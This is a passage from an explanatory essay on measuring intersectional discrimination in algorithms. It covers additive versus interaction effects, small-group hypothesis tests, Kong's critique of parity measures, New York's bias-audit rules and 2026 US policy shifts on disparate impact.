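Adding the two equations and simplifying shows that Black women must have the same rate as white men, and that Black men and white women must then share a rate too. Kearns and colleagues' toy case fits, since its classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man, but almost no other case does. An employer that turned away only Black women would not count as discriminating intersectionally, because it would also have to treat white men equally badly. The cases that led Crenshaw to coin the term "intersectionality" would not count either. It would be better to define the pure case by the baseline comparisons, so that white women and Black men both fare as well as white men and only Black women fare worse.

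The choice of scale creates a subtler problem for the multiple dataset. Its definition requires a zero interaction in percentage points, but the coefficients act on a score that the simulation turns into a yes or no. If they acted on the log-odds and the bank approved 80 percent of white men, the rates for the other groups would be 63, 62 and 41 percent. The additive prediction for Black women would be 45 percent, leaving an interaction of −4 points. The simulation uses a different formula, but effects that add in the score may not add in the approval rates if those rates do not rise in a straight line with the score.

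### What the ranking of the datasets shows

Kanubala and Valera found a smaller disparity between the highest and lowest groups in the intersectional dataset than in the multiple one. The coefficients in the table would alone produce the opposite result, because Black women's total is 2.00 in the intersectional dataset and 1.75 in the multiple one. The most likely reason for the difference is that race and sex can also affect education, income and the loan requested, but the paper does not list the sizes of those effects.

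A fairer comparison keeps the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups the same and varies only how it arises. The table compares two banks this way, each with four equal groups of applicants. Both banks approve 80 percent of white men and 40 percent of Black women. One bank approves 60 percent of both white women and Black men, so the effects of race and gender add exactly. The other approves 80 percent of both groups.

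| Measure | Additive effects only | Only Black women affected |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| slift | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| elift | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Subgroup violation | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Interaction | 0 | −40 points |

Two of the measures don't differ between the banks. The other two are higher when only Black women are affected, because the average is then higher and Black women are further below it. So the datasets that scored higher did so because they had larger gaps, not because these measures are inherently more sensitive to additive discrimination.

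The scaling causes further difficulties. To put the measures on one chart, Kanubala and Valera rescaled each of them:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Scaling sets the lowest score across the five datasets to 0 and the highest to 1, whatever their original values. The near-zero results for the unbiased data therefore show only that those data scored lowest or almost lowest, and the measures may still give false positives. Scaled scores also can't show that a classifier amplified a disparity, because the scores for the original decisions and for the predictions are scaled separately. If the unbiased data have a scaled score above zero, some biased dataset must have scored lower, possibly by chance, since the test data had only about 625 applicants per group.

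The first two rows of the table confirm Kanubala and Valera's more modest conclusion that a score from any of these measures does not show whether a disparity is additive. Kanubala and Valera recommend causal models that separate direct, indirect and interaction effects. A simpler first step is to publish the interaction beside the parity score, because their formula for the interaction needs only the four group rates.

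### How much inequality is additive in recent studies

Health researchers usually compare additive effects with interactions using two figures from MAIHDA. The VPC is the share of all variation that lies between groups, and the PCV is the share of that between-group variation that additive effects explain.

In the largest recent example, *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* (Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues, 2026) divided about 450,000 people in UK Biobank, a British medical database, into 320 groups by household income, neighbourhood deprivation, sex, ethnicity and age. *Intersectionality in Digital Health Literacy and Digital Health Application Use in Germany* (Hannemann, Houska and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,200 adults online and divided them into 30 groups by gender, education and generation. The survey asked how well they could find and use health information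 online, and whether they regularly used a health app.

| Outcome | Country | VPC | PCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | UK | 6.5% | 73.5% |
| Obesity, by BMI | UK | 11.1% | 80.5% |
| Fat mass index | UK | 25.2% | 96.5% |
| Obesity, by fat mass | UK | 9.9% | 83.3% |
| Waist-to-height ratio | UK | 9.1% | 78.0% |
| Digital health literacy | Germany | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Use of a health app | Germany | 6.8% | 100% |

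Most published values are at the upper end of this range. *The relationship and heterogeneity of family participation and social participation* found a PCV of 85.3 percent for older people's social activities and gives a median of 92.9 percent for earlier health research. The lowest value it gives is −37.9 percent, which Hannemann and colleagues print without the minus sign. A true share can't be negative, but the estimate can be if the estimated variance between groups increases when the analyst adds the attributes.

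Of the two German results, the PCV for literacy has a margin of error from 3.3 to 95.0 percent, so it is compatible with almost any mixture of additive and interaction effects. For the other, app use, the model estimated the remaining variance between groups at exactly zero, which gives a PCV of 100 percent. Hannemann and colleagues call this a boundary estimate and say that small interactions may still exist. When they grouped people by conventional age bands instead of generations, the PCV fell to 96.8 percent.

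Inequality can also be large when the pattern is additive on the log-odds scale, as it was for app use. The predicted rate was 53.2 percent for highly educated women in Generation Z and 15.5 percent for male baby boomers with basic education. An additive pattern on the log-odds scale can still include an interaction in percentage points. For men with basic education in the oldest generation, the predicted rate is 16.4 percent. The study's odds ratios imply that higher education alone would raise this rate to about 29 percent, belonging to Generation Z alone to 33 percent, and both together to 51 percent. Adding the two separate increases would give 46 percent. A PCV of 100 percent is therefore compatible with an interaction of 5 percentage points.

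### Why the additive share is usually high

According to Evans and colleagues, VPCs are low because people differ for countless reasons, and a category such as "woman" or "Black" is only a rough guide to someone's experiences. They argue that PCVs are high because inequality follows a consistent pattern for many outcomes. For example, if being treated as Black exposes people to many kinds of discrimination, Black people may have worse health than white people at every income and age, and among both women and men. The additive effects then describe most of the inequality, and interactions account only for departures from that pattern.

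Part of the additive share also comes from how the model divides the variance. Suppose a study has many equal-sized groups, half of them women and half of them Black, and Black women score 10 points below everyone else, who all score the same. Women then average 5 points less than men, and Black people 5 points less than white people, so the model attributes 12.5 of the 18.75 total variance between groups to these two additive effects. The PCV would be about 67 percent, even though the entire disadvantage is specific to Black women. A PCV of 93 percent would also require a good deal of ordinary additive inequality, but this example shows that the PCV is a poor measure of how much disadvantage is particular to a group.

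A PCV can also be high because one attribute has a very large effect. Hutchinson and colleagues found that only 3.5 percent of the between-group variance in fat mass was interactive, compared with 26.5 percent for BMI. Yet the interactions in fat mass were larger, with a variance of 15.5 against 4.9 for BMI, and both outcomes were in units close to percentage differences. Women have much more body fat than men, so sex alone creates a large variance between groups, and the interactions make up only a small share of it. When the researchers classified people as obese using different fat-mass thresholds for men and women, the interactive share rose to 16.7 percent.

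Interactions can matter in practice even when they account for a small share of the variation. Among people under 55 with high incomes in affluent areas, the additive model predicted a BMI gap of about 1.5 between Black and white people, for both women and men. With interactions included, the gap was 2.2 among women and 0.4 among men. In the most deprived areas, Black men with higher incomes had higher BMIs, contrary to the general pattern, so a programme aimed only at poorer people might miss them. Across all 320 groups, the interactions widened the range of predicted BMI from 4.9 to 6.7 units. That is a 37 percent increase, although the paper gives 26.9 percent, which is the increase divided by the wider range.

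A shortage of data can also make interactions look rarer than they are. *LLM GerryMandering* tested how 13 openly available language models rate invented people with different combinations of attributes. On average, only 3.0 percent of the combinations differed from the additive prediction. The test rarely gives false alarms. On artificial data without interactions, it flagged an average of 0.09 out of 738 combinations per dataset. But a second experiment, which changed the attributes of otherwise identical people, found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models that the first test had too little data to detect.

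### Whether a null result refutes intersectionality

Some researchers treat interactions as the test of intersectionality. Evans and colleagues quote Block and colleagues (2023), who wrote that if the interactions are zero, "there is no empirical support for intersectionality". Others go further and argue that an intersectional analysis is not worth doing when inequality is mostly additive. On this reading, a median PCV of 93 percent counts against the theory, because two or three separate effects describe most of the inequality between groups, and an analyst can estimate them with far less data.

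Evans and colleagues reject the inference because they regard intersectionality as a framework that directs attention to interlocking systems such as racism and sexism, not as a hypothesis that one regression could refute. If the interactions are zero, a general statement such as "Black people have worse health than white people by this amount" is a fair summary for every group. Otherwise, the researcher has to say which groups the statement fits.

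Systems could interlock and still produce additive averages. Suppose a company's managers think Black men are threatening and keep them out of jobs with customers, while they think Black women are too outspoken and mark down their appraisals. Each practice lowers the affected group's promotion rate by 10 percentage points relative to white colleagues of the same sex. The racial gap is then the same for men and women, so the interaction is zero. But the two groups face different stereotypes, and a remedy for one practice would leave the other in place. The interaction can also be zero because opposite effects cancel, for example if Black women face an extra barrier at one stage and benefit from a targeted scheme at another.

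But a researcher who says that a zero interaction is no evidence against intersectionality can't then present a large one as evidence for it. If both results support the framework, the size of the interaction doesn't test it. Hutchinson and colleagues come close to treating large interactions as evidence when they attribute theirs to "a large unique effect" of people's social position and link this to the theory, though they concede that food environments, culture or health care might be responsible. Hannemann and colleagues found almost no interaction but still conclude that intersecting positions matter because disadvantages accumulate.

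The dispute is easier to settle for particular claims than for the framework as a whole. For example, researchers can test the claim that Black women at a company fare worse than its treatment of white women and Black men would predict. A precise estimate of the interaction near zero, on a stated scale, counts against that claim. It would not count against Crenshaw's original description, which allows for both additive and non-additive discrimination, or show that Black women face no disadvantage.

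## Which groups to count and how small they may be

Knowing how Black women fare at a company doesn't establish whether Black women are the right group to examine. The company may treat Black women over 50, or disabled Black women, differently from other Black women. But as an auditor divides people into smaller groups, there is less data on each group.

### Kong's dilemma

Kong argues that this problem creates a dilemma for anyone who defines fairness as parity across intersecting groups. In her example, a company trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of applications and counts employees as successful if they stayed at least four years and were promoted at least once. Most of the successful employees were white men. Asian women were rarely promoted and many left, so the algorithm learns to prefer white men. The company could respond by equalising selection rates across every combination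 of race and sex.

The records may also contain other patterns. Suppose Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities usually succeeded, while Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from West Coast universities usually did not. The algorithm would learn this preference too. The company would then have to decide whether the second group needs protection, as Asian women do, or whether its poor record is a coincidence.

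If a company protects every possible group, it has to keep dividing people until each group contains one person. Thirty yes-or-no attributes define 2³⁰ groups, or about a billion, which is only about eight people per group even if everyone in the world is included. Parity between individuals would then mean giving every applicant the same chance of a job. Kong objects that such a rule ignores race and sex, and so does nothing in particular for women of colour.

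If the company stops earlier, critics can call the stopping point arbitrary. Kearns and colleagues cover only groups with a simple definition and enough data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cover only groups that an algorithm can identify efficiently. Kong replies that a group may appear rarely in the data because of the oppression it suffers. Leaving it out for lack of data would then repeat the gerrymandering these standards were meant to prevent.

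Commentators suggested to Kong that the law's list of protected attributes could limit which attributes to count. She answers that such lists change, and that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new. A group can also be missing because nobody recorded it. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, on airport body scanners. The operator has to press a button for "male" or "female", and the machine flags any body that differs from its model of that sex. It flags Costanza-Chock either way. If the machine's data have no nonbinary category, an auditor cannot compare the false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers with the rate for others.

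The scanner example is convincing, because no statistical rule can select a group that the data leave out. The charge of arbitrariness is weaker, because some stopping points are easier to defend than others, even if critics can dispute any of them. The company could ask whether a difference follows a pattern of exclusion that also exists outside the firm, as differences by race and sex do, or whether visa status is standing in for national origin. The coast on which someone studied would rarely justify a separate group. These are historical and moral judgments, as Kong insists. The dilemma shows that a parity measure can't replace them, but a company that has made them can still use parity to check its results.

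### The regress in feminist philosophy

The objection predates its use against algorithms. In one version, "Black oppression" is a misleading category because oppression differs for Black men and Black women. By the same reasoning, "Black women's oppression" is misleading because it differs for rich and poor Black women, and the division continues through sexuality, disability and religion. Nancy Ehrenreich wrote in 2002 that identity groups tend to split until the individual is the only cohesive unit left. Georgia Warnke asked what would become of a women's perspective if there were only rich and poor women, or European and non-European women, and each of these groups could be divided again. Their concern is mainly political, since a movement needs a group to represent.

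Kong (2022) defends intersectionality against this charge in *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory*. She argues that the critics imagine identity as a string of beads, a metaphor she takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman. In their picture, one bead is labelled "woman" and another "Asian", each bead is the same for everyone who has it, and every extra bead divides women further.

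Kong replies that identities change with people's circumstances. Many Asian Americans had tried to live up to the stereotype of a "model minority" that works hard and does not complain about racism. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, strangers treated them as carriers of disease. Some then set up organisations to record attacks, and Asian American feminists built alliances with other feminists of colour. What it meant to be Asian differed in each case, and in the alliances it brought groups together instead of dividing them.

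Kong thinks the regress threatens only views that reduce intersectionality to combinations of categories, so she can use it against parity measures and still defend intersectionality. Her defence does little for an auditor, who has to put each applicant in some row of a table even if the meaning of the categories changes. It is more useful as a warning about comparisons over time. Asian women's rates from before and during the pandemic may reflect responses to different stereotypes, although the label is the same.

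Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, accept more of the objection. They argue that intersectionality leads to a regress whenever it is read as a thesis, whether about oppression, the law or social science. They propose treating it instead as a regulative ideal, a principle that guides inquiry without describing an achievable end state. Investigators would assume that existing classifications can always inform one another further. An auditor could start with race and sex, then check whether age or disability changes the result, treating each set of groups as provisional. The regress is then harmless because nobody has to reach its end. Each report still has to stop somewhere, usually because the data run out.

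### What 25 people can show

Suppose an algorithm makes the right prediction for 80 percent of the people tested in some group. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number tested, and a 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.64 standard errors on either side. With 2,500 people, the interval runs from 79 to 81 percent. With 25, it runs from 67 to 93 percent, so the algorithm's error rate for this group could be as low as 7 percent or as high as 33 percent.

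Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, regard this as a moral problem as well as a statistical one. They want a solution to meet a minimal standard of justice, use its concepts consistently and be incentive compatible, meaning that people do best by behaving as its designer intends.

They oppose weighting each gap by the group's size, as Kearns and colleagues do. One good reason to agree is that a group's share of the population doesn't show how much is known about it. A group that makes up 1 percent of 10 million people has 100,000 members, enough to measure its error rate almost exactly, yet the weighting would shrink a 50-point gap to half a point. Uncertainty about a gap is a reason to collect more data or report a range, but it doesn't reduce the harm to each member.

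Himmelreich and colleagues sketch an alternative based on simple hypothesis tests, which can start from either of two presumptions. An auditor who applies the optimist's test presumes that the algorithm is good enough for a group until the data show otherwise. With the pessimist's test, the auditor presumes that it is not good enough until the data show that it is. The table applies both to invented groups, with a required accuracy of 75 percent and a 5 percent risk of wrongly abandoning the presumption:

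| People tested | Measured accuracy | 90% interval | Optimist's test | Pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 44% to 76% | Pass | Fail |
| 25 | 84% | 72% to 96% | Pass | Fail |
| 2,500 | 60% | 58% to 62% | Fail | Fail |
| 2,500 | 84% | 83% to 85% | Pass | Pass |

The tests agree about the large groups, but for the small ones the result depends only on the presumption, not on the measured accuracy. A developer who expects the optimist's test has a reason to collect as little data as possible on small groups, because a gap that can't be detected counts as a pass. The pessimist's test gives the developer a reason to collect more. If the measured accuracy stayed at 80 percent, the developer would need to test about 174 people to pass.

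The pessimist's test can also be impossible for a small group to pass. By an exact calculation, a group of ten would fail even if the algorithm were right about all ten, because an algorithm with 75 percent accuracy would get all ten right 5.6 percent of the time. A hospital that insisted on this test might have to withhold a useful diagnostic tool from a small minority, or from everyone. Which test is better depends on which mistake would do more harm. An auditor can also run both and, if they disagree, report "not enough data", which is more honest than a pass or a fail.

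### A test that adapts to the size of the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for groups of any size. It compares a group's selection rate with the rate for everyone else. The auditor first counts how many people were selected and how many were rejected, both inside and outside the group.

If each set contains at least 30 people, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. If any set is smaller, the auditor uses a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the likely rates, called a prior. The default prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each of the four sets. A computer then draws many plausible pairs of rates and records the gap for each pair. With either method, the auditor reports a violation if the 95 percent interval for the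 gap excludes zero.

In the 1,000-applicant example, the employer selected only 20 Black women, so they need the Bayesian estimate. The other groups are large enough for the Wald test:

| Group | Gap from everyone else | 95% interval | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | +17 points | +10 to +23 | Yes, advantaged |
| White women | 0 | −7 to +7 | No |
| Black men | −6 points | −14 to +1 | No |
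| Black women | −33 points | −41 to −24 | Yes, disadvantaged |

The result for Black men depends on which group they are compared with. "Everyone else" includes Black women, whose low rate lowers the average. Black men's rate is 15 points lower than that of white men alone, a gap 3.5 times its standard error.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how small a group can be before the test has no chance of detecting a disadvantage. This depends on how common rejection is:

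| Rejected in the whole population | Rejections needed to show a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 in a group of 10 |
| 50% | 9 in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 in a group of 35 |

The last row follows from a formula. If an algorithm rejects all n members of a group, the default prior gives a probability of rⁿ⁺¹ that the group's true rejection rate is below the population's rate, r. The result counts as a violation only if this probability is under 2.5 percent. When r is 0.9, n must be at least 35, since 0.9³⁶ is about 2.3 percent. Small groups are therefore hardest to protect where most people are rejected, as in applications for very competitive jobs.

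The default prior treats all selection rates as equally likely in advance, which is a poor assumption when nearly everyone is accepted. If the algorithm rejects only 10 percent of the population and rejects a group's only member, the same formula gives a probability of 0.1², or 1 percent. The test would then report a violation based on one person, although one person in ten would be rejected under equal treatment.

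Ferrara and colleagues tried the method on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, splitting each at random into training and test data 20 times. They compared it with the common practice of flagging any gap over 10 points. This fixed limit flagged some small groups where the interval included zero. It also flagged one COMPAS group in about half of the test sets, while the new method consistently found no violation there. In a large Adult group, the fixed limit missed a gap that was under 10 points but too consistent to be chance. No single limit on the size-weighted gap could reproduce the new method's results either.

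The most extreme case was two girls under 18 in the Adult data whose race was listed as "Other". The classifier predicted a high income for neither. A Wald test would put the gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points. That range is far too narrow for two people, because the formula estimates no variation in a group whose members all got the same prediction. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, which correctly reflects how little can be learned from two people. It is centred above zero because the default prior pulls the girls' estimated rate up to 25 percent, higher than the rate for everyone else. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data, the upper end fell to between 0 and 4 points.

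The cut-off of 30 people matters little. In the Adult data, the number of violations found across all groups and all 20 divisions was 1,159 with a cut-off of 1, 1,098 with 10 and 1,097 with 30. The number of groups matters more, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "no-power zone" for the range where a group is too small for any result to count as a violation. The term is helpful because it stops people from treating the lack of a finding as evidence that the group is treated fairly. The method otherwise leans toward optimism, since the auditor presumes parity until the data contradict it. Ferrara and colleagues go too far when they write that a group of ten needs nine rejections for a "legitimate discrimination complaint". Their test needs nine rejections, but the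 ten people could also base a complaint on a manager's emails or a written policy, which would be evidence even if only one of them had been rejected.

### Coarse and fine categories

A group can be too broad as well as too small. "Asian and Pacific Islander", for example, includes Japanese, Hmong, Cambodian and Indian Americans, whose situations can differ greatly. The grouping began as a political alliance in the late 1960s, inspired by the Black civil rights movement, and became a US census category in 1990. A federal mandate split it in two in 1997, but researchers often still combine the two groups.

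In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested whether such detail helped the fairness methods of the time. Using the same Californian data as in their experiment on Black women, they trained a neural network and five fairness methods, treating Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two groups or as more than ten. They measured the results on the finest groups, whichever grouping they had used in training. For each group, they calculated the average probability that the model gave to people who really had the outcome, such as a high income, and then took the largest difference between groups.

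Training on the finest labels did not always give the smallest difference. In predicting long commutes, the best result came from Kearns and colleagues' method with only two groups, where the largest difference fell to 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, learning accidental features of a few people, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined. They excluded groups with fewer than 300 people, so they could not test the smallest ones.

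They also found no consistent pattern for people whose race was recorded as "Other". Treating them as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment, but for income, two of the methods did better after the researchers reassigned each person to the racial group of the person with the most similar record. Part of the explanation is that 97 percent of people who chose "Other" in the 2000 census also said they were Hispanic, so the label was not just a residual category.

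Wang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing training categories by experiment and knowledge of the setting, but evaluating the model on the finest categories available, with error bars. This advice is sensible and makes Kong's dilemma less severe, because a company can combine groups to train a better model and still keep them separate when it checks who is worse off.

Health and social researchers face the same choice when they define groups for MAIHDA. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, used a survey of more than 42,000 staff and students at 46 European universities and research organisations to model whether they had experienced gender-based violence. Humbert defined groups by eight characteristics, including gender, sexual orientation, age and disability, and fitted a model for each of the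 255 possible selections of them.

The VPC, the share of variation that lies between groups, ranged from 1 to 21 percent depending on which characteristics Humbert used. It was higher when these included age or the distinction between students and staff. The number of groups made no significant difference. Using all eight characteristics gave a VPC of 11 percent, with about 1,120 groups containing at least one person.

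Some of the highest values are doubtful. Disability alone, with two groups, had a VPC of 20 percent, but adding the other seven characteristics almost halved it. Dividing groups further can't reduce the true variation between them if every person counts equally. In Humbert's regression, disabled people had about 1.5 times the odds of experiencing violence, after adjustment for other characteristics. A difference of that size between two groups would give a VPC of roughly 3 percent. The 20 percent figure is most likely a result of having far too few groups to estimate a variance. This weakens the finding about the number of groups, since some of the least reliable values come from the smallest selections.

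Dividing people by all eight characteristics left 39 percent of the groups with one person and only 22 percent with ten or more. With shrinkage, members' own data would contribute almost nothing to the estimates for most of these groups. Earlier researchers disagree on a minimum size. Humbert cites one study that implies 50 people per group and another that suggests 5 to 20 but accepts some smaller groups. Humbert recommends using many groups to find out whether intersecting positions matter overall, and fewer to estimate how common violence is in each one. That distinction is more useful than any fixed minimum, because a study with 1,120 groups can show a general pattern but provide very little information about most of the groups.

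### A working rule in New York

Regulators have to settle these questions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotions. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two, using the categories from federal employment reports. Asian women form a single category, and the rules do not require categories for age or disability.

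The rules settle Kong's dilemma by imposing one list of groups on every employer, which has the advantage that employers cannot choose the groups that make their tools look best. The rules also let the auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the number of people in the category and their selection rate.

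The 2 percent limit has the same fault as weighting by size, because it depends on a group's share of applicants instead of how many people are in it. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a category of 1,500 people, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. Among 200 applicants, the auditor would have to calculate one for a category of six. A limit based on the width of the confidence interval would make more sense.

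The duty to publish the figures matters more than the ratio. Black women were under 2 percent of GM's workforce, so an auditor applying the same rule could have left them out of the ratios but would still have had to publish their number and the share who kept their jobs.

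## Whether equal rates are fair to a group with a history of exclusion

New York's ratios do not depend on a group's history. Swapping the labels "Black women" and "white men" throughout the records of the employer with 1,000 applicants would make the audit as a whole look no better or worse. Wang and colleagues find this surprising in research on intersectionality, because the history of oppressed groups matters so much to the theory.

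### What happens when two groups exchange labels

After the exchange, the data contain 400 Black women with a selection rate of 60 percent and 100 white men with a rate of 20 percent.

| Measure | Original labels | Labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 40 points | 40 points |
| Differential fairness, ε | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Largest subgroup violation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Group with the lowest rate | Black women | White men |

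None of the three scores changes. If the groups swapped rates but kept their own numbers of applicants, the largest subgroup violation would rise to 0.07, but only because the low rate would then apply to 400 people instead of 100, not because of either group's history.

A single score also hides the groups in the middle. Wang and colleagues point out that rates of 10, 20 and 80 percent produce the same largest gap as rates of 10, 60 and 80 percent.

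### Whether fairness training changes the order of the groups

Wang and colleagues suggested reporting the order of the groups beside the gap. They trained models to predict high incomes from their Californian census data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Using the same measure as in their test of Asian and Pacific Islander categories, they ranked the groups from 1 (highest) to 4 and averaged the ranks over five runs:

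| Training method | Largest gap | Rank of group with fewest high earners | Rank of group with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 13.9 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Reductions | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Foulds and colleagues' penalty | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| GroupFair | 18.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Kearns and colleagues' game | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Four of the five fairness methods cut the gap by at least half, but the group with the fewest high earners still ranked below the group with the most. These results are from 2022 and cover methods published between 2018 and 2020, so they are not evidence about newer ones.

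A rank doesn't show how far apart groups are, and being last by a tenth of a point is hardly an injustice. Wang and colleagues answer that small differences compound if every system puts the same group last. For example, if a career has five stages, and each stage passes 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of another, the second group's chance of passing all five is 73 percent of the first group's.

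In a further test with more groups, they measured how closely the order in the model's results followed the order in the data. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of groups and calculates

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical orders score 1 and reversed orders score −1. The correlation was statistically significant for five of the six algorithms, counting the one without a fairness method. Which algorithm was best also depended on the measure. Kearns and colleagues' method had the smallest gap, while reweighting followed the existing order least.

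Tau can also be misleading. The employer that redistributed its places to pass the checks on race and sex reversed the order of white men, white women and Black men, but left Black women last. Three pairs of groups kept their order and three changed it, so tau is zero, which could be read as meaning that nothing remained of the old hierarchy.

The ranking test also has the problem of exchanged labels, because it takes the hierarchy from the outcomes in the data. Exchanging two labels throughout would leave tau unchanged. The test can detect that a model preserves an existing order, but it doesn't show whether exclusion produced that order. Wang and colleagues also recommend choosing comparisons for their social context instead of automatically comparing the highest group with the lowest, and this choice does depend on who the groups are. One of their examples, taken from McCall, compares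 Latina domestic workers with an earlier generation of African American domestic workers. At GM, an analyst might compare Black women with the white women in the cushion room.

### Kong's admissions case

Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and an algorithm makes the decisions. Equal admission rates of one third would admit ten of the men and one of the women. Kong argues this would be unfair because it would reproduce Black women's near-absence from American philosophy. Black people made up 1.1 percent of the field's PhDs in a 2018 survey, compared with 8.8 percent of all doctorates, and by a 2016 estimate only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the United States. Kong blames a shortage of mentors, departments that do not take subjects such as Black feminist thought seriously, and a culture that discourages Black women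 from applying. White men do not face these obstacles, so she suggests the algorithm may need to admit two or even all three of the women.

If the programme has 11 places, the choices are:

| Black women admitted | Their rate | White men admitted | Their rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 9 | 30% |
| 3 | 100% | 8 | 27% |

Because there are so few women, the preference raises each woman's chance by 33 or 67 percentage points and lowers each man's by 3 or 7. Both of Kong's alternatives would fail a parity test as unfair to white men.

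Whether the unequal rates are fair depends heavily on the applicants' qualifications, which Kong does not describe. If two of the women were among the 11 best applicants, the programme could admit both without any preference, and the unequal rates would be consistent with treating everyone alike. If it had to pass over better-prepared men to admit them, Kong would need to show either that the obstacles made the women's records look weaker than they should, or that repairing the field's exclusion justifies passing over those men.

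### Fairness as more than distribution

Kong's second argument is that fairness involves more than how benefits are distributed. She draws on Iris Marion Young, who held that a theory of justice should start from domination and oppression. Kong uses mortgage lending to illustrate her objection that parity leaves out the causes of disparities. In 2017, American lenders rejected 18.4 percent of Black applicants and 8.8 percent of white applicants, a gap she traces partly to the credit-scoring system and to wealth inequality that dates back to slavery and segregation.

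Young also objected to treating opportunities as goods that someone can hand out. She argued that a person has an opportunity when the surrounding conditions enable them to do something. A place on a philosophy course gives less opportunity to a student whose department dismisses her subject.

Some harms involve no allocation. Kong cites Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "black girls" once returned mostly pornographic sites, which Google later fixed. Comparing the rate of pornographic results with the rate for "white girls" could still have exposed this harm. But equal rates would be a poor remedy, because Google could have achieved them by returning more pornography for "white girls".

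This argument fits poorly with Kong's remedy in the admissions case, which is to distribute places differently. Admitting all three women would not address the reasons why only three applied. Kong accepts that a more even distribution is desirable, and she would presumably want to address those reasons too.

She uses "weak fairness" for the usual approach, in which developers find bias in an algorithm and then remove it, and "strong fairness" for using algorithms to challenge oppression. Under strong fairness, developers of a tool that predicts reoffending would ask whether its purpose is to keep people in prison longer or to help them avoid returning, and they would consult defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges. This is her best example, because the purpose changes what a high score does to someone. Overestimating a group's risk harms its members if a high score leads to a longer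 sentence, but underestimating it may do more harm if a high score leads to housing or treatment for addiction. A developer could not tell which mistake to avoid from equal error rates alone.

### The case for treating present applicants alike

The tenth man in the admissions case loses his place if the programme admits a second woman, although he may never have excluded anyone. If the programme chose her because of her race and sex, he has the same kind of complaint that Black women had at GM, though without their history of exclusion. On this view, a fairness test should give the same result when the group labels are swapped.

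American federal agencies have moved firmly towards this position. In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which argues that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes. The office also objects to holding employers liable for unequal results without regard to their likely intent, arguing that this pushes them to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others.

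Kong thinks an employer should have to do more than reach parity, while the office thinks even a duty to reach parity would be too demanding. The office would treat a disparity only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. In the hiring example, Black women would have to identify the practice that caused their 20 percent rate. If the employer could give a rational business reason for that practice, they would also have to show that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller disparity.

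Several other changes restrict preferences in the United States:

- In 2023, the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at two universities were unconstitutional, as HR Dive (2026) recounts. Kong had published her admissions case the year before, and an American university would now find her remedy very hard to defend.
- In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court unanimously required the same standard of evidence from majority and minority plaintiffs who allege unequal treatment, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.
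- The federal employment regulator, the EEOC (2026), voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

The law has changed less than the agencies' policy. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allowed some voluntary preferences by employers, still stand. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or stop private and state-law claims over unequal results. The four-fifths guideline may not last, however. Law360's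 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's guidelines on unequal results had gone to the White House for review.

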